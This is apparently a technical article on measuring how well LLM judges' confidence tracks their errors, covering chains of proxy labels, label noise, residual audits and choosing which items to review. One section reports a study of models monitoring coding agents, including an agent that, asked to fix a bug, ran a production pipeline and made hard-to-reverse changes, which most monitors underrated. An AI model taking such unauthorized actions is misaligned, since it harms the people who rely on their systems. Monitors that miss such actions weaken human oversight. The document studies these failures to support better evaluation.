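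Errors in the reference are probably another part of the explanation. Each agent's success rate has a standard error of about 3 to 6 percentage points, so chance can reverse the order of two agents less than 10 points apart. In some of the 27 cases, the judge may therefore have preferred the better agent. Averaging more judges can't fix errors in the reference.

Bodhwani and colleagues did reduce errors by leaving a pair unranked when the gap between the two agents' judge scores was small enough to be sampling noise. Depending on the threshold, 31% to 49% of the close pairs were still ranked, and the error rate on those fell to 14.8%. At the stricter end this would be 4 errors in 27 pairs, so the improvement rests on small numbers. Still, score spread should detect this kind of error, because sampling noise can easily reverse the order of two averages that are close together.

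Comparing judges from different providers also revealed a bias that would not have been visible in one judge's scores alone. Claude Opus 4.8 scored agents higher than GPT-5.5 did on a seven-point scale, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for agents built on Claude models. The disagreement revealed this bias because the two judges didn't share it.

Agreement can mislead even among human raters if they share a blind spot. Three people rated 150 of the conversations without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. They agreed well about how satisfying the conversations were, with a reliability of 0.79 (1 is perfect). But the agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying, almost the same as the 57.3% in the whole sample. Two LLM judges closely reproduced these human ratings, so adding them to the panel would have increased agreement without revealing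 the failures.

A judge with more information revealed some errors. In the full set of conversations, 40.2% had failed. A judge that saw only the dialogue and rated satisfaction gave high scores to conversations that failed 32.7% of the time. The figure was 20.0% when the judge could also see the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the shop's systems, and was told to check whether the problem was solved.

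## Measuring the relationship through a chain of proxies

Every measure of confidence depends on the reference label used to decide which verdicts are wrong. That label is often the verdict of a stronger model, which someone once checked against human ratings. The human ratings may themselves stand in for something else, such as whether the customer's problem was solved. Each rater in this chain of proxies costs more than the one before and deserves more trust. Teams usually test a confidence signal at the cheapest link and assume the result holds for the whole chain. But a stronger judge that repeats the cheap judge's mistakes can make the signal look much better than it is, while random mistakes in the labels make it look worse.

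### The error at each link

Let *s* be the cheap judge's score, *j* the stronger judge's score, *h* the human label and *q* the outcome of interest, all on the same scale. The total error is

*q* − *s* = (*q* − *h*) + (*h* − *j*) + (*j* − *s*).

This reverses the sign used for judge error so far, so a negative value now means that the judge was too generous.

In the support example, reply 2 promises a delivery date the shop can't meet. The judge gave it 9 and the human gave it 2. If a stronger judge with the same prompt also gives it 9, and the order goes so badly that the outcome deserves a 1, the total error is −1 − 7 + 0 = −8. A team that compares only the two judges measures just the last term, which is zero.

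For the part of the chain up to the human label, the squared error is

(*h* − *s*)² = (*h* − *j*)² + (*j* − *s*)² + 2(*h* − *j*)(*j* − *s*).

Comparing the cheap judge with the stronger one measures only (*j* − *s*)². To see what this leaves out, split each judge's error into a shared part *c* and a part of its own, *d*:

*s* = *h* + *c* + *d*ₛ and *j* = *h* + *c* + *d*ⱼ.

If the parts average zero and are uncorrelated, the cheap judge's true mean squared error is var(*c*) + var(*d*ₛ), and the mean squared difference between the judges is var(*d*ₛ) + var(*d*ⱼ). The comparison therefore replaces the shared error with the stronger judge's own error. A confidence signal that responds to *d*ₛ but not to *c* will appear to perform well in this comparison, however large *c* is.

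### A count example

In a hypothetical example, a cheap judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 items and gets 200 wrong. A stronger judge makes 120 of the same errors and 20 others. A team flags the cheap judge's low-confidence verdicts for review.

| Who is wrong | Items | Flagged | Do the judges disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cheap judge | 80 | 50 | Yes |
| Both judges | 120 | 12 | No |
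| Only the stronger judge | 20 | 5 | Yes |
| Neither | 780 | 75 | No |

If the team uses the stronger judge's verdicts as labels, it counts the 100 disagreements as the cheap judge's errors, and the flag catches 55 of them. The cheap judge actually made 200 errors, and the flag catches 62 of them.

| | Measured against the stronger judge | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge's accuracy | 90% | 80% |
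| Share of errors flagged | 55% | 31% |
| Share of flagged verdicts that are wrong | 39% | 44% |
| Share of unflagged verdicts that are wrong | 5% | 16% |
| AUROC of the flag | 0.73 | 0.605 |

The flag still finds more errors than chance would. It marks 142 items, and 142 items picked at random would contain about 14% of the errors. But the error rate among accepted verdicts is three times what the team believes. Checking the flagged items wouldn't reveal this, because slightly more of them are wrong than the team expects, so the flag would appear to work.

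The example assumes that the judges share errors mainly where the cheap judge is confident. Rao and Callison-Burch found this on rubrics, where other judges repeated nearly all of the cheap judge's most confident mistakes. If low confidence had flagged shared and unshared errors equally often, comparison with the stronger judge would have given roughly the right share of errors caught, but still the wrong error rate.

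### Random mistakes in the labels

Labels can also be wrong in ways that have nothing to do with the judge, for example when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button. Such mistakes make a good confidence signal look worse. Let *a* be the share of verdicts labelled correct that are really wrong, and *b* the share of verdicts labelled wrong that are really correct. To compute the observed AUROC, an evaluator draws one verdict from each labelled group. There are three possibilities:

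- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and the correct verdict has the higher confidence as often as the true AUROC implies.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability *ab*, and the comparison is reversed.
- Exactly one label is wrong, so the two verdicts are really of the same kind and the comparison is a coin flip.

Adding these up gives

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

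*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proves a more general version of this result for training classifiers on labels that contain mistakes. It holds when the mistakes don't depend on confidence once you know whether the verdict was right.

Suppose a judge is wrong on 200 of 1,000 verdicts and 10% of the labels are flipped at random. Then 740 verdicts are labeled "correct", of which 20 are really wrong, so *a* is 0.027. The other 260 are labeled "wrong", of which 80 are really correct, so *b* is 0.308. The factor is 0.665, and a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.70.

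The same 10% of flipped labels lowers the measured AUROC more when the judge is more accurate. If only 50 of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong, the flipped labels create 95 false errors and leave 45 real ones. The factor falls to 0.32, and a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.59. So confidence can seem to stop predicting errors as a judge improves, only because labelling mistakes make up a larger share of the recorded errors.

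When label errors are independent, they move AUROC towards 0.5. For signals tested on the same items, the distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) calls AUROC "noisy but unbiased" under such errors. This is correct for comparisons between signals, but not for the AUROC values themselves.

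### Labels that share a bias with the signal

The ranking of the signals can change when the label's mistakes are related to confidence. Santilli and colleagues studied this case by testing eight uncertainty signals for answers to factual questions, varying only the method that decided whether an answer was correct. Some methods counted words shared with a reference answer, some compared numerical representations of the meaning, and some used a language model's judgment.

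Changing how answers were labelled right or wrong changed which signals came out best, partly because of answer length. Some signals, such as the probability of the whole answer, assign more uncertainty to longer answers. A common word-matching measure also scores longer answers lower, even when they are right. Because both are biased by length, the signal appears to predict errors. Using length alone as the measure of uncertainty did about as well as real signals under word-matching labels, but came last when a language model supplied the labels.

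Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models to produce the labels, because these agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers. More importantly for judges, they warn that if the same model supplies both the label and the uncertainty signal, the errors in the two may be correlated, which could inflate the result. They also suggest that vocabulary or writing style could link a stated confidence to a language model's label, and that such a link would be harder to spot than one through length.

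Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, give a more extreme example. They scored how much two models' responses differed in the first 50 characters and used that score to predict when only one model would refuse a request. The AUROC was 0.985 against keyword labels taken from the same 50 characters, but 0.592 against a judgment of the complete responses. One model often opened with a stock phrase about its thinking process and the other with "I cannot provide", so both the score and the keywords showed a difference even when both models went on to refuse. This happened in 11 of the 13 pairs that the keywords marked as disagreements.

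People can disagree about what counts as a refusal, and Weon and Kang report that this result depends on how refusals are labelled. Their better evidence comes from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. When both the score and a string-matching label used the first 50 characters, the score's AUROC was 0.184 higher against that label than against actual correctness. With 120 characters or more, the gap was at most 0.045. They suggest applying the string-matching label to text that the score has not used. For a judge, the equivalent is a label from someone with different information, such as an employee who can look up delivery times.

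*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that a researcher could exploit this by picking the correctness measure that most improves a favoured method's rank. In its analysis, biased labels distort the results in proportion to how many items they affect and how differently the signal ranks those items from the rest. In the count example, the stronger judge mislabels 140 of the 1,000 items, and most of these are shared errors that confidence scores don't reveal.

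An observed AUROC of 0.70 could therefore come from a good signal measured against labels with random noise, or from a poor signal measured against a judge that misses the same errors, and the AUROC alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Why correlations do not chain

A team may know that its cheap judge correlates at 0.6 with a stronger judge, and that the stronger judge correlates at 0.7 with human labels. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that the cheap judge correlates at 0.42 with the human labels. But if *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the correlations at the two links, the end-to-end correlation can be anything between

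*r*₁*r*₂ − √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)) and *r*₁*r*₂ + √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)).

For 0.6 and 0.7, that is 0.42 ± 0.57, or from −0.15 to 0.99.

We can see this by treating each set of scores as an arrow, where the correlation between two sets is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees, and 0.7 to about 46 degrees. If the arrows for the cheap judge and the human lie on the same side of the stronger judge's arrow, the angle between them can be as small as 8 degrees. If they lie on opposite sides, it can be as large as 99 degrees, which corresponds to a slightly negative correlation.

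The multiplied value is right only if the cheap judge's scores and the human's are uncorrelated after controlling for the stronger judge's score. Suppose answers vary independently in fluency and accuracy. The stronger judge weights both equally, the cheap judge scores only fluency, and the human scores only accuracy. The stronger judge's scores then have a correlation of 0.71 with the cheap judge's and with the human's. Multiplying the two correlations gives 0.5, but the true correlation between the cheap judge and the human is zero.

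The same bounds apply to confidence. If the cheap judge's uncertainty correlates at 0.6 with its apparent errors, and those correlate at 0.7 with its real errors, its uncertainty could still be uncorrelated with its real errors. The end-to-end correlation is certain to be positive only when *r*₁² + *r*₂² is greater than 1. Two correlations of 0.8 meet that condition, but the end-to-end correlation could still be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. Each further link widens the range.

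### A monitoring study with labels from other models

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) is a careful study whose chain of proxies stops one step short of human labels. The AI safety organisation tested 16 models as monitors of coding agents. Each model read records of coding sessions, called trajectories, and scored how serious a failure was from 1 to 10. The researchers made 2,904 trajectories by having a language model insert failures, such as exposed passwords, leaked personal data and unauthorised deletions, into real sessions.

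The reference labels came from a separate pipeline in which several models scored, reviewed and corrected each case. Unlike the monitors, these models were told which failure had been inserted. The researchers adjusted the pipeline until its labels matched their intuitions in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand. This does check the labels against human judgment, but the sample is small, and the 99% agreement is optimistic if they used the same cases to adjust the pipeline.

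A judge scores well by agreeing with the pipeline, whether or not the pipeline is right. Apollo Research calls this circularity its most important caveat. The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference labels, but its correlation with Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.93, so the two models agreed with each other more than either did with the reference.

The researchers also subtracted each model's score from the reference label and correlated these residuals between models. The correlations reached 0.78 within the Claude family and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Suppose a team used one Claude model as the reference for another, and the pair had a residual correlation of 0.78 and equal error variances *v*. By the formula for two judges, the variance of their disagreement would be 2*v*(1 − *r*) = 0.44*v*, less than half the error variance measured against the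 pipeline's labels.

Averaging repeated scores from one model barely reduced the average error for most models, because repetition removes noise but not bias. GPT-5.5 alone was off by 0.90 points on average. Averaging its scores with those of Claude Opus 4.8 reduced the error to 0.85, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced it to 0.82. The best-performing combinations all used more than one model family, but the researchers chose them using the same data they tested them on, so the gains are upper limits.

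Mixing model families doesn't help when every model errs in the same direction. In one session, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, making changes that were hard to reverse. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 gave it 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. The large spread is a useful warning here, but any average of these scores is too low because they are all below the reference.

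### What a shared reference can hide

Residual correlations such as 0.78 have a problem of their own, because all the residuals use the same reference label. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that random error in the reference looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. If a label is 2 points too low, every judge appears 2 points more generous than it is. For two judges with true error variance *v* and true error correlation *r*, a reference with independent error variance *t* gives an observed correlation of

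(*rv* + *t*) / (*v* + *t*).

If the reference were as noisy as the judges, the residuals of two judges with unrelated errors would have a correlation of 0.5. If the noise in Apollo Research's labels had half the variance of the judges' errors, an observed correlation of 0.78 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.67 between those errors. Reference noise can't explain the whole pattern, because it affects every pair of judges and the Gemini models' residuals showed no comparable family structure.

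A biased reference has the opposite effect. If the models behind the labels make the same mistakes as the judges, those mistakes cancel in the residuals. Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the panel, because the judges' scores alone can't reveal it. Afrin and Shihab show that for any set of scores, you can move the assumed true quality up or down and change all the judges' errors to match, without changing any of the scores.

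They propose using two references instead of one. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are two people's ratings of the same item, then averaged over many items,

mean of (*s* − *h*₁)(*s* − *h*₂) = mean squared error of the judge,

provided the raters' errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the judge's. For example, if the judge gives 7 and the raters give 4 and 5, the item contributes 3 × 2 = 6. A single rater's noise would inflate the squared error, but in the product the two raters' independent errors average out. A team can compute this separately for high-confidence and low-confidence items, to see whether the judge's real error is larger where its confidence is lower.

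The method worked in simulations where the two references were independent by design. Suitable references are harder to find in practice. When Afrin and Shihab compared two learned models from different families, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. With correlations this low, the two models can't both be good measures of quality.

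### The residual audit in Causal Judge Evaluation

Teams often want to take a judge they have already checked and reuse it on a new model or prompt. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) offers a three-step test of whether they can.

1. On a small labelled set from the original system, the team fits a map *f* from the judge's score to the expected label. If the judge favours long answers, the map can also take length into account.
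2. For each new system, the team collects about 50 to 200 new labels and calculates the residual, *h* − *f*(*s*), on each item.
3. If the average residual differs from zero by more than chance allows, the team fits a new map or stops reporting absolute scores for that system.

They tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5 supplied the reference labels on a scale from 0 to 1. They fitted the map on one Llama model's answers. It passed the test on a rerun of the same model, on a larger Llama model and on the original model with a different prompt. It failed on a system told to give unhelpful answers. The map predicted an average score of roughly 0.79 for that system, but the reference labels averaged about 0.48, which gives an average residual of −0.31.

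The unhelpful system still ranked last, so the comparison between systems held. With GPT-5 labels on 5% of the items, the method ordered pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time at the largest sample size, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Across all settings, it ordered them correctly 94% of the time. Without the map, the usual 95% confidence intervals around the cheap judge's average never contained the true value.

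The audit also showed that GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code, with an average residual of −0.065. Which items the team labels also matters. In a separate test on pairs of answers, answer A won about 51% of the time. When A won 30% or 70% of the labelled pairs instead, estimates from the map were off by 0.14 in one direction or the other.

Passing the audit doesn't show that the average residual is zero. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 50 labels has a 95% margin of error of about 0.055, so a bias of 0.04 could easily go unnoticed. Also, the labels in the main experiment came from GPT-5, so the experiment tested the link between two judges but didn't test the link between GPT-5 and people.

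The larger limit on using the audit to test whether confidence tracks error is that it checks an average. If a judge scores half the items 0.3 too high and the other half 0.3 too low, the residuals average zero regardless of its confidence on each item. In the support example, nearly equal averages hid large errors in the same way.

Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that errors can cancel, and suggest also checking the average residual within ten bands. This could reveal, for example, a judge that is too generous at the top of its range and too harsh at the bottom. But positive and negative errors can also cancel within a band. To test whether confidence tracks error, a team has to sort the items by confidence and compare the average *size* of the residual, |*h* − *f*(*s*)|, across bands.

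The two properties are also independent in the other direction. A judge that scores every item a full point too high would fail an audit with the old map, but its confidence might still identify its least reliable scores once the team subtracted that point.

### Correcting for human error

People make mistakes too, so a human label is not the end of the chain. Choi and colleagues extend their audit method to imperfect human labels. For a judge's yes-or-no verdicts, let θ be the share that are really correct. Suppose the human reviewer marks a correct verdict as correct with probability *g*, and a wrong verdict as correct with probability *f*ₕ. The share of verdicts that the reviewer marks as correct is then

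*m* = *g*θ + *f*ₕ(1 − θ), so θ = (*m* − *f*ₕ) / (*g* − *f*ₕ).

If the judge is right on 80% of items, *g* is 0.95 and *f*ₕ is 0.10, the reviewer will mark 78% as correct. The formula corrects this figure to 80%.

The correction matters more when comparing confidence bands. If the judge is right on 90% of its high-confidence verdicts and 60% of its low-confidence ones, the reviewer will mark 86.5% and 61% as correct. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 25.5, a factor of *g* − *f*ₕ, or 0.85. Dividing the observed gap by that factor recovers the true gap, as long as the reviewer is equally reliable in both bands. The reviewer may not be, because items that make a judge unsure are often hard for people too.

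Estimating *g* and *f*ₕ requires a set of items for which the truth is known, for instance because experts discussed each one and agreed. Errors in these estimates carry over into the corrected result, and labelling more ordinary items doesn't remove them. Choi and colleagues note that without evidence of this kind, one noisy label per item is generally not enough to determine the true accuracy.

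A similar correction can recover how often a judge accepts wrong answers, but only if the judge's and the human's mistakes are independent given whether the answer is actually correct. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, and the human has the error rates above.

| Estimate of how often the judge accepts a wrong answer | Independent mistakes | The judge accepts every wrong answer that the human accepts |
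|---|---|---|
| True rate | 30% | 30% |
| Human labels taken as the truth | 41% | 35% |
| After the correction | 30% | 22% |

The correction is exact if the human and the judge make mistakes independently. But if they share as few as 20 wrong answers out of 1,000, the correction makes the judge look better than it is, and the uncorrected figure is closer to the truth.

### Testing the whole chain on one sample

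Separate results for each link can't be combined, so a team needs some items that every rater in the chain has rated. This sample can be small compared with the number of items the judge rates, but it has to be random.

1. Draw items at random from those the judge will handle in use, whatever its confidence in them. If some kinds of item are rare, the team can sample more of them and weight the results accordingly.
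2. For each item, record the cheap judge's verdict and confidence, the stronger judge's verdict, a human label and, where possible, the real outcome. The human should not see either judge's verdict, since that could create the shared errors the test is meant to find.
3. Report how well the raters agree at each link and from end to end. Then report the correlation between the cheap judge's uncertainty and the size of its error, measured separately against the stronger judge, the human and the outcome. For yes-or-no verdicts, report AUROC.
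4. Count how many of the cheap judge's errors the stronger judge repeats, and how many of those have high confidence.
5. Have a second person rate some of the items independently, and have experts settle a subset. Use these to correct for human error, and report the results with and without the correction, because the correction depends on independence.
6. Repeat the residual audit when the model, prompt or type of customer changes. If it fails, test the confidence signal again as well.

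The last link is often the hardest to measure because outcomes arrive late or not at all. A shop learns about a missed delivery weeks after the chat, and a customer who leaves may never say why. A team without outcome data can still test confidence against human labels, but should state that the result is based on those labels. Human approval and success can differ, as Bodhwani and colleagues found with customer-service agents.

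In the count example, a random sample of 200 items would contain about 40 of the cheap judge's errors, and low confidence would flag about 12 of them. If we scored the same sample against the stronger judge, we would count about 20 errors, 11 of them flagged. These numbers are too small to estimate either rate precisely. But we would see that the stronger judge had repeated about 24 of the 40 errors, so more labels from that judge would not help.

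## Why a likely error is not always the item most worth reviewing

A confidence signal can track judge error well and still flag items that are less worth reviewing than others. Some errors have almost no effect, and on some items a human's rating is no more correct than the judge's. A team with a limited budget needs to know how much it would gain by reviewing an item, which depends on more than the chance that the judge is wrong.

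### The chance of an error and the cost of one

Let *W* be everything the team can observe about an item before reviewing it, such as the judge's scores and stated confidence. If reviewers correct every wrong verdict and leave the right ones alone, then

E[gain given *W*] = P(wrong given *W*) × E[loss given *W*, if the verdict is wrong].

Suppose an online shop's judge is wrong about tone in 40% of replies and about delivery dates in 5%. Each error about tone costs €2, and each error about delivery dates costs €60. Reviewing a verdict therefore saves €0.80 on average for tone and €3 for delivery dates. A team that ranked verdicts by their chance of being wrong would still review all the tone verdicts first.

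AUROC and the risk-coverage curve for right and wrong verdicts count every error the same, so they measure only the chance of error. The average absolute error includes the size of each error, but only in points on the rating scale, which may have little to do with the error's consequences.

If every error costs the same, the identity implies that a verdict is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of an error, is more than the cost of a review. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold of this kind for content moderation, with the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of a missed error. On those figures, only verdicts with more than a 64% chance of being wrong are worth reviewing. The paper's cost formula implies a threshold of 32% instead, because it adds a cost for each missed error and also subtracts a credit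 for each one caught, which counts the same saving twice.

The identity also assumes that a reviewer can correct every error. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. They calculate review value by multiplying the estimated chance of error by how fixable the error is and how much harm it does, then dividing by the cost of the review. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which they had deliberately made wrong. With a budget of 144 reviews, ranking by risk alone caught about 142 wrong answers, and ranking by review value caught 144. But only about 43 of the errors caught by the risk ranking were fixable from the available evidence, compared with 102 for the review-value ranking.

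The queue based on review value left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because most of them have low fixability scores in the benchmark. Park and colleagues chose the harm and fixability scores themselves, and their measure gives a reviewer no credit for withholding a wrong answer that can't be repaired. But the shop would avoid most of the harm from the impossible delivery promise in reply 2 just by not sending the reply.

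### Choosing the best of four answers

Landesberg applied the gain identity to a common task, in which several models answer the same prompt and a judge picks the answer the user will see. The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The answer with the highest score was selected, with ties broken at random.

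Each answer also had a reference label from 0 to 1, which Landesberg took as given from an earlier evaluation pipeline. The systems that wrote the answers match those in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, where GPT-5 produced the labels, so these labels may also have come from a model rather than from people.

The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation in scores (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference) was between prompts, since some prompts got poor answers from every model. Recognising those prompts raises the overall correlation but doesn't help to choose among four answers to one of them. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. Its picks achieved 21% of the improvement over random picks that perfect picks would have achieved.

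This leaves a lot to gain from review. Reviewing a prompt here means getting the reference labels for all four answers and showing the user the best one. The gain is the best answer's label minus the label of the judge's choice. Landesberg compared several ways to choose which prompts to review. The table gives the average reference label of the answers users would see.

| Prompts reviewed | Random choice | Smallest margin first | Margin and mean score | Best possible choice |
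|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.814 |
| 25% | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.834 |
| 50% | 0.812 | 0.814 | 0.822 | 0.845 |

The last column shows how much a good signal for choosing prompts could improve the results. These figures imply that reviewing the tenth of prompts where review helps most would give about half of the gain from reviewing everything, and reviewing the top quarter would give over 80%. Yet reviewing the prompts with the smallest margin between the top two scores was about as good as picking prompts at random.

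The judge was right slightly more often when the margin was wide (correlation +0.063). But when it was wrong, the loss tended to be slightly larger at wider margins (correlation +0.03). These two effects roughly cancelled, and the correlation between margin and gain was −0.033.

Landesberg calls a judge "confidence-calibrated" if its choices are more often correct when its margins are wider, and "value-of-information calibrated" if review improves the result less when they are wider. GPT-5 was weakly confidence-calibrated, but the gain from review was roughly U-shaped, highest for ties and for very wide margins. Landesberg attributes this to two kinds of prompt that can produce wide margins. On an easy prompt, one answer is clearly better and the judge finds it. On a hard prompt where most answers are mediocre, the judge may favour one for a superficial reason and miss a much better one.

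The average of the four scores helps separate these cases, because a low average suggests a hard prompt. When the top scores tied, the expected gain was 0.124 if the average was below 0.7 (scores rescaled to 0–1) and 0.052 if it was above 0.9. A model using both margin and average captured 11% of the possible improvement over random selection at a 10% budget, 18% at 25% and 31% at 50%. Margin and average together still explained only 2.8% of the variation in gain, compared with 0.1% for margin alone.

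Landesberg also proves a limit on any such method. If Δ is the expected gain given what the team can observe, and *b* is the share of prompts it can review, then

improvement over random ≤ sd(Δ) × √(*b*(1 − *b*)).

The improvement equals the covariance between being selected and Δ, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. If the expected gain is nearly the same for every prompt, given what the team knows, no ranking will do much better than chance.

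### Signals that predict the size of the loss

On a subset of 500 prompts, Landesberg tried two signals that take more effort to collect. The first was the standard deviation of five scores for each answer. The second was the width of a 95% confidence interval that Landesberg asked the judge to give with each score.

| Signal | Correlation with gain | Average label at a 25% budget | Share of possible improvement |
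|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 0.798 | 0% |
| Margin | +0.01 | 0.800 | 5% |
| Spread of five scores | +0.26 | – | – |
| Width of stated interval | +0.26 | 0.808 | 26% |
| Best possible choice | – | 0.836 | 100% |

This comparison was not a fair test of margin. The two highest scores tied on 99% of these prompts, so the margin was almost always zero and could not rank most of them. The result shows that one round of coarse scores is a poor basis for choosing prompts, but it doesn't show that margins are uninformative in general. A better test would use the margin between averages of five scores, which tied at the top on only 29% of prompts. The paper gives the same 99% figure when it describes the main data. If that figure holds for all 5,000 prompts, the results for wide margins in the main test come from only about 50 of them.

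The stated intervals were too narrow, with the 95% intervals covering the true value only 74% of the time. Interval width was still useful for ranking prompts, just as a judge with poor calibration can have good discrimination.

Interval width mostly tracked the size of the loss. For single prompts, its correlation with the judge being wrong was only +0.08, but among the prompts the judge got wrong, its correlation with the size of the loss was +0.34. A team that tested interval width only as an error detector, for example by its AUROC, would probably have rejected the best signal in the study. This may be because the judge gives wide intervals when the answers differ a lot in quality, which would increase the loss from a wrong choice without making that choice much more likely.

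Landesberg also reports far higher correlations with gain: 0.96 for interval width and 0.97 for the spread of scores. These come from sorting the 500 prompts into five bins and correlating the bin averages, which inflates a correlation, as explained earlier. If the signal follows a bell curve and the relationship is linear, a correlation of 0.26 across individual prompts should become about 0.93 across five bins, so the binned figures add very little to the 0.26.

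In the same analysis, the spread of scores had a correlation of −0.22 with the judge being wrong across the five bins, so the prompts with the most spread appeared to have slightly fewer errors, though larger ones. The same caution applies here, because a correlation this weak could easily be chance with only five points.

The evidence for interval width is better. When Landesberg split the subset, the correlation between interval width and gain was 0.25 on 350 prompts and 0.31 on the other 150. The correlation was weaker elsewhere, at 0.13 on mathematics problems with verified answers and 0.10 in a further test on 300 prompts.

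That further test checked whether asking for an interval helps only because it makes the judge think longer, which doesn't seem to be the case. Telling the judge to think step by step raised the output from 6 tokens to 287 and lowered accuracy from 39% to 35%, and the margin was still unrelated to gain. Asking for an interval took 21 tokens and left accuracy unchanged.

Scoring each answer five times requires more calls than scoring it once, but a few of the extra calls may provide most of the benefit. Landesberg simulated scoring each answer once and rescoring only the top two when the margin was below 0.10. This gave 87% of the accuracy gain with 23% of the extra calls.

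### Three ways to ask for confidence

Besides comparing stated and token probabilities, Landesberg had the judge rate its confidence from 1 to 5 beside the verdict. The paper reports no calibration error for these ratings, so its advice to prefer an explicit probability over a rating is not based on a measured difference in calibration.

All three methods address which answer is better, but not how much better, and the gain from a review depends on both. A judge could give a probability of 0.55 both for two nearly identical answers and for two very different answers whose quality it can't tell apart. A review would be worth much only in the second case. No study described here has asked a judge directly how much would be lost if its verdict were wrong, though the results for interval width suggest that this is worth trying.

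### Ambiguity and ignorance

Sometimes reviewing an item doesn't help because it has no single right rating, like the curt but correct refusal in reply 7 of the support example. If the team paid for another label on that reply, they would learn little except that people disagree about the rating.

The obvious way to find uncertain items doesn't show whether more labels would settle them. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels per sentence pair for the ChaosNLI dataset. In each of two pairs, three of the five original annotators had said that the second sentence followed from the first, and two that it neither followed from nor contradicted it.

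| First sentence | Second sentence | Five labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person glides with a huge parachute at sunrise | The person is falling to safety | 3 follows, 2 neither | 50 follows, 50 neither |
| A woman sits on a bench wearing headphones | She is listening to music | 3 follows, 2 neither | 7 follows, 93 neither |

After five labels, the two pairs looked equally uncertain. Another 95 labels for each confirmed that people disagree about the parachute but reversed the majority for the headphones. The uncertainty about the parachute came from ambiguity (aleatoric uncertainty), while the uncertainty about the headphones came from having too few labels (epistemic uncertainty).

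Entropy gives a way to write down the difference. The entropy of a set of shares *p* is

H(*p*) = −Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ,

which is 0 bits when everyone chooses the same label and 1 bit when people split evenly between two. Let *p* now be the true shares in the whole pool of raters, which the team doesn't know, and let *m* be its best estimate of them. If *y* is the next label the team would collect, then

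H(*m*) = E[H(*p*)] + I(*y*; *p*).

The left side is the total uncertainty about the next label. E[H(*p*)] is the disagreement the team expects to find in the pool, which is ambiguity. I(*y*; *p*) is the information one more label would give about the pool, which measures ignorance.

A ranking by total entropy can place two items level even when another label would help with only one of them. Suppose a team's best estimate for a yes-or-no question is 50/50, which is 1 bit of entropy. If the team knows that annotators are evenly split, all of that entropy is ambiguity, and another label gives no information. If the team knows that annotators all agree but doesn't know which answer they would give, all of it is ignorance, and a single label settles the question.

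In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues used the information term to choose which training examples to label. They argued that total entropy is a bad guide because it keeps selecting examples whose labels are inherently noisy.

### Counting the judge's prediction as labels

To split the entropy, a team needs to know how much evidence lies behind its estimate. Lail gets this by treating the judge's prediction as if it were a small number of human labels. The judge predicts what share of the pool will choose each label, and a number called trust, λ, states how many labels that prediction is worth. Real labels are then simply added to these pseudo-labels:

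α = λ × (predicted shares) + (labels counted so far).

The estimate *m* is α divided by the sum of its entries. These entries are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe beliefs about shares that add up to 1.

Suppose a judge predicts that 60% of raters will say "follows", 30% "neither" and 10% "contradicts", and the team gives this prediction the weight of five labels. Then α is (3, 1.5, 0.5). The team collects five real labels, one "follows" and four "neither", which brings α to (4, 5.5, 0.5). The estimate moves to 40%, 55% and 5%, halfway between the prediction and the real labels because they have equal weight.

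The table shows the entropies, in bits, for this item and for a second item that has no labels yet. The judge predicts 80%, 15% and 5% for the second item, again with a trust of five.

| Item | Total entropy | Expected disagreement | Information from one more label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1, no labels | 1.295 | 1.064 | 0.231 |
| Item 1, five labels | 1.219 | 1.098 | 0.121 |
| Item 2, no labels | 0.884 | 0.686 | 0.198 |

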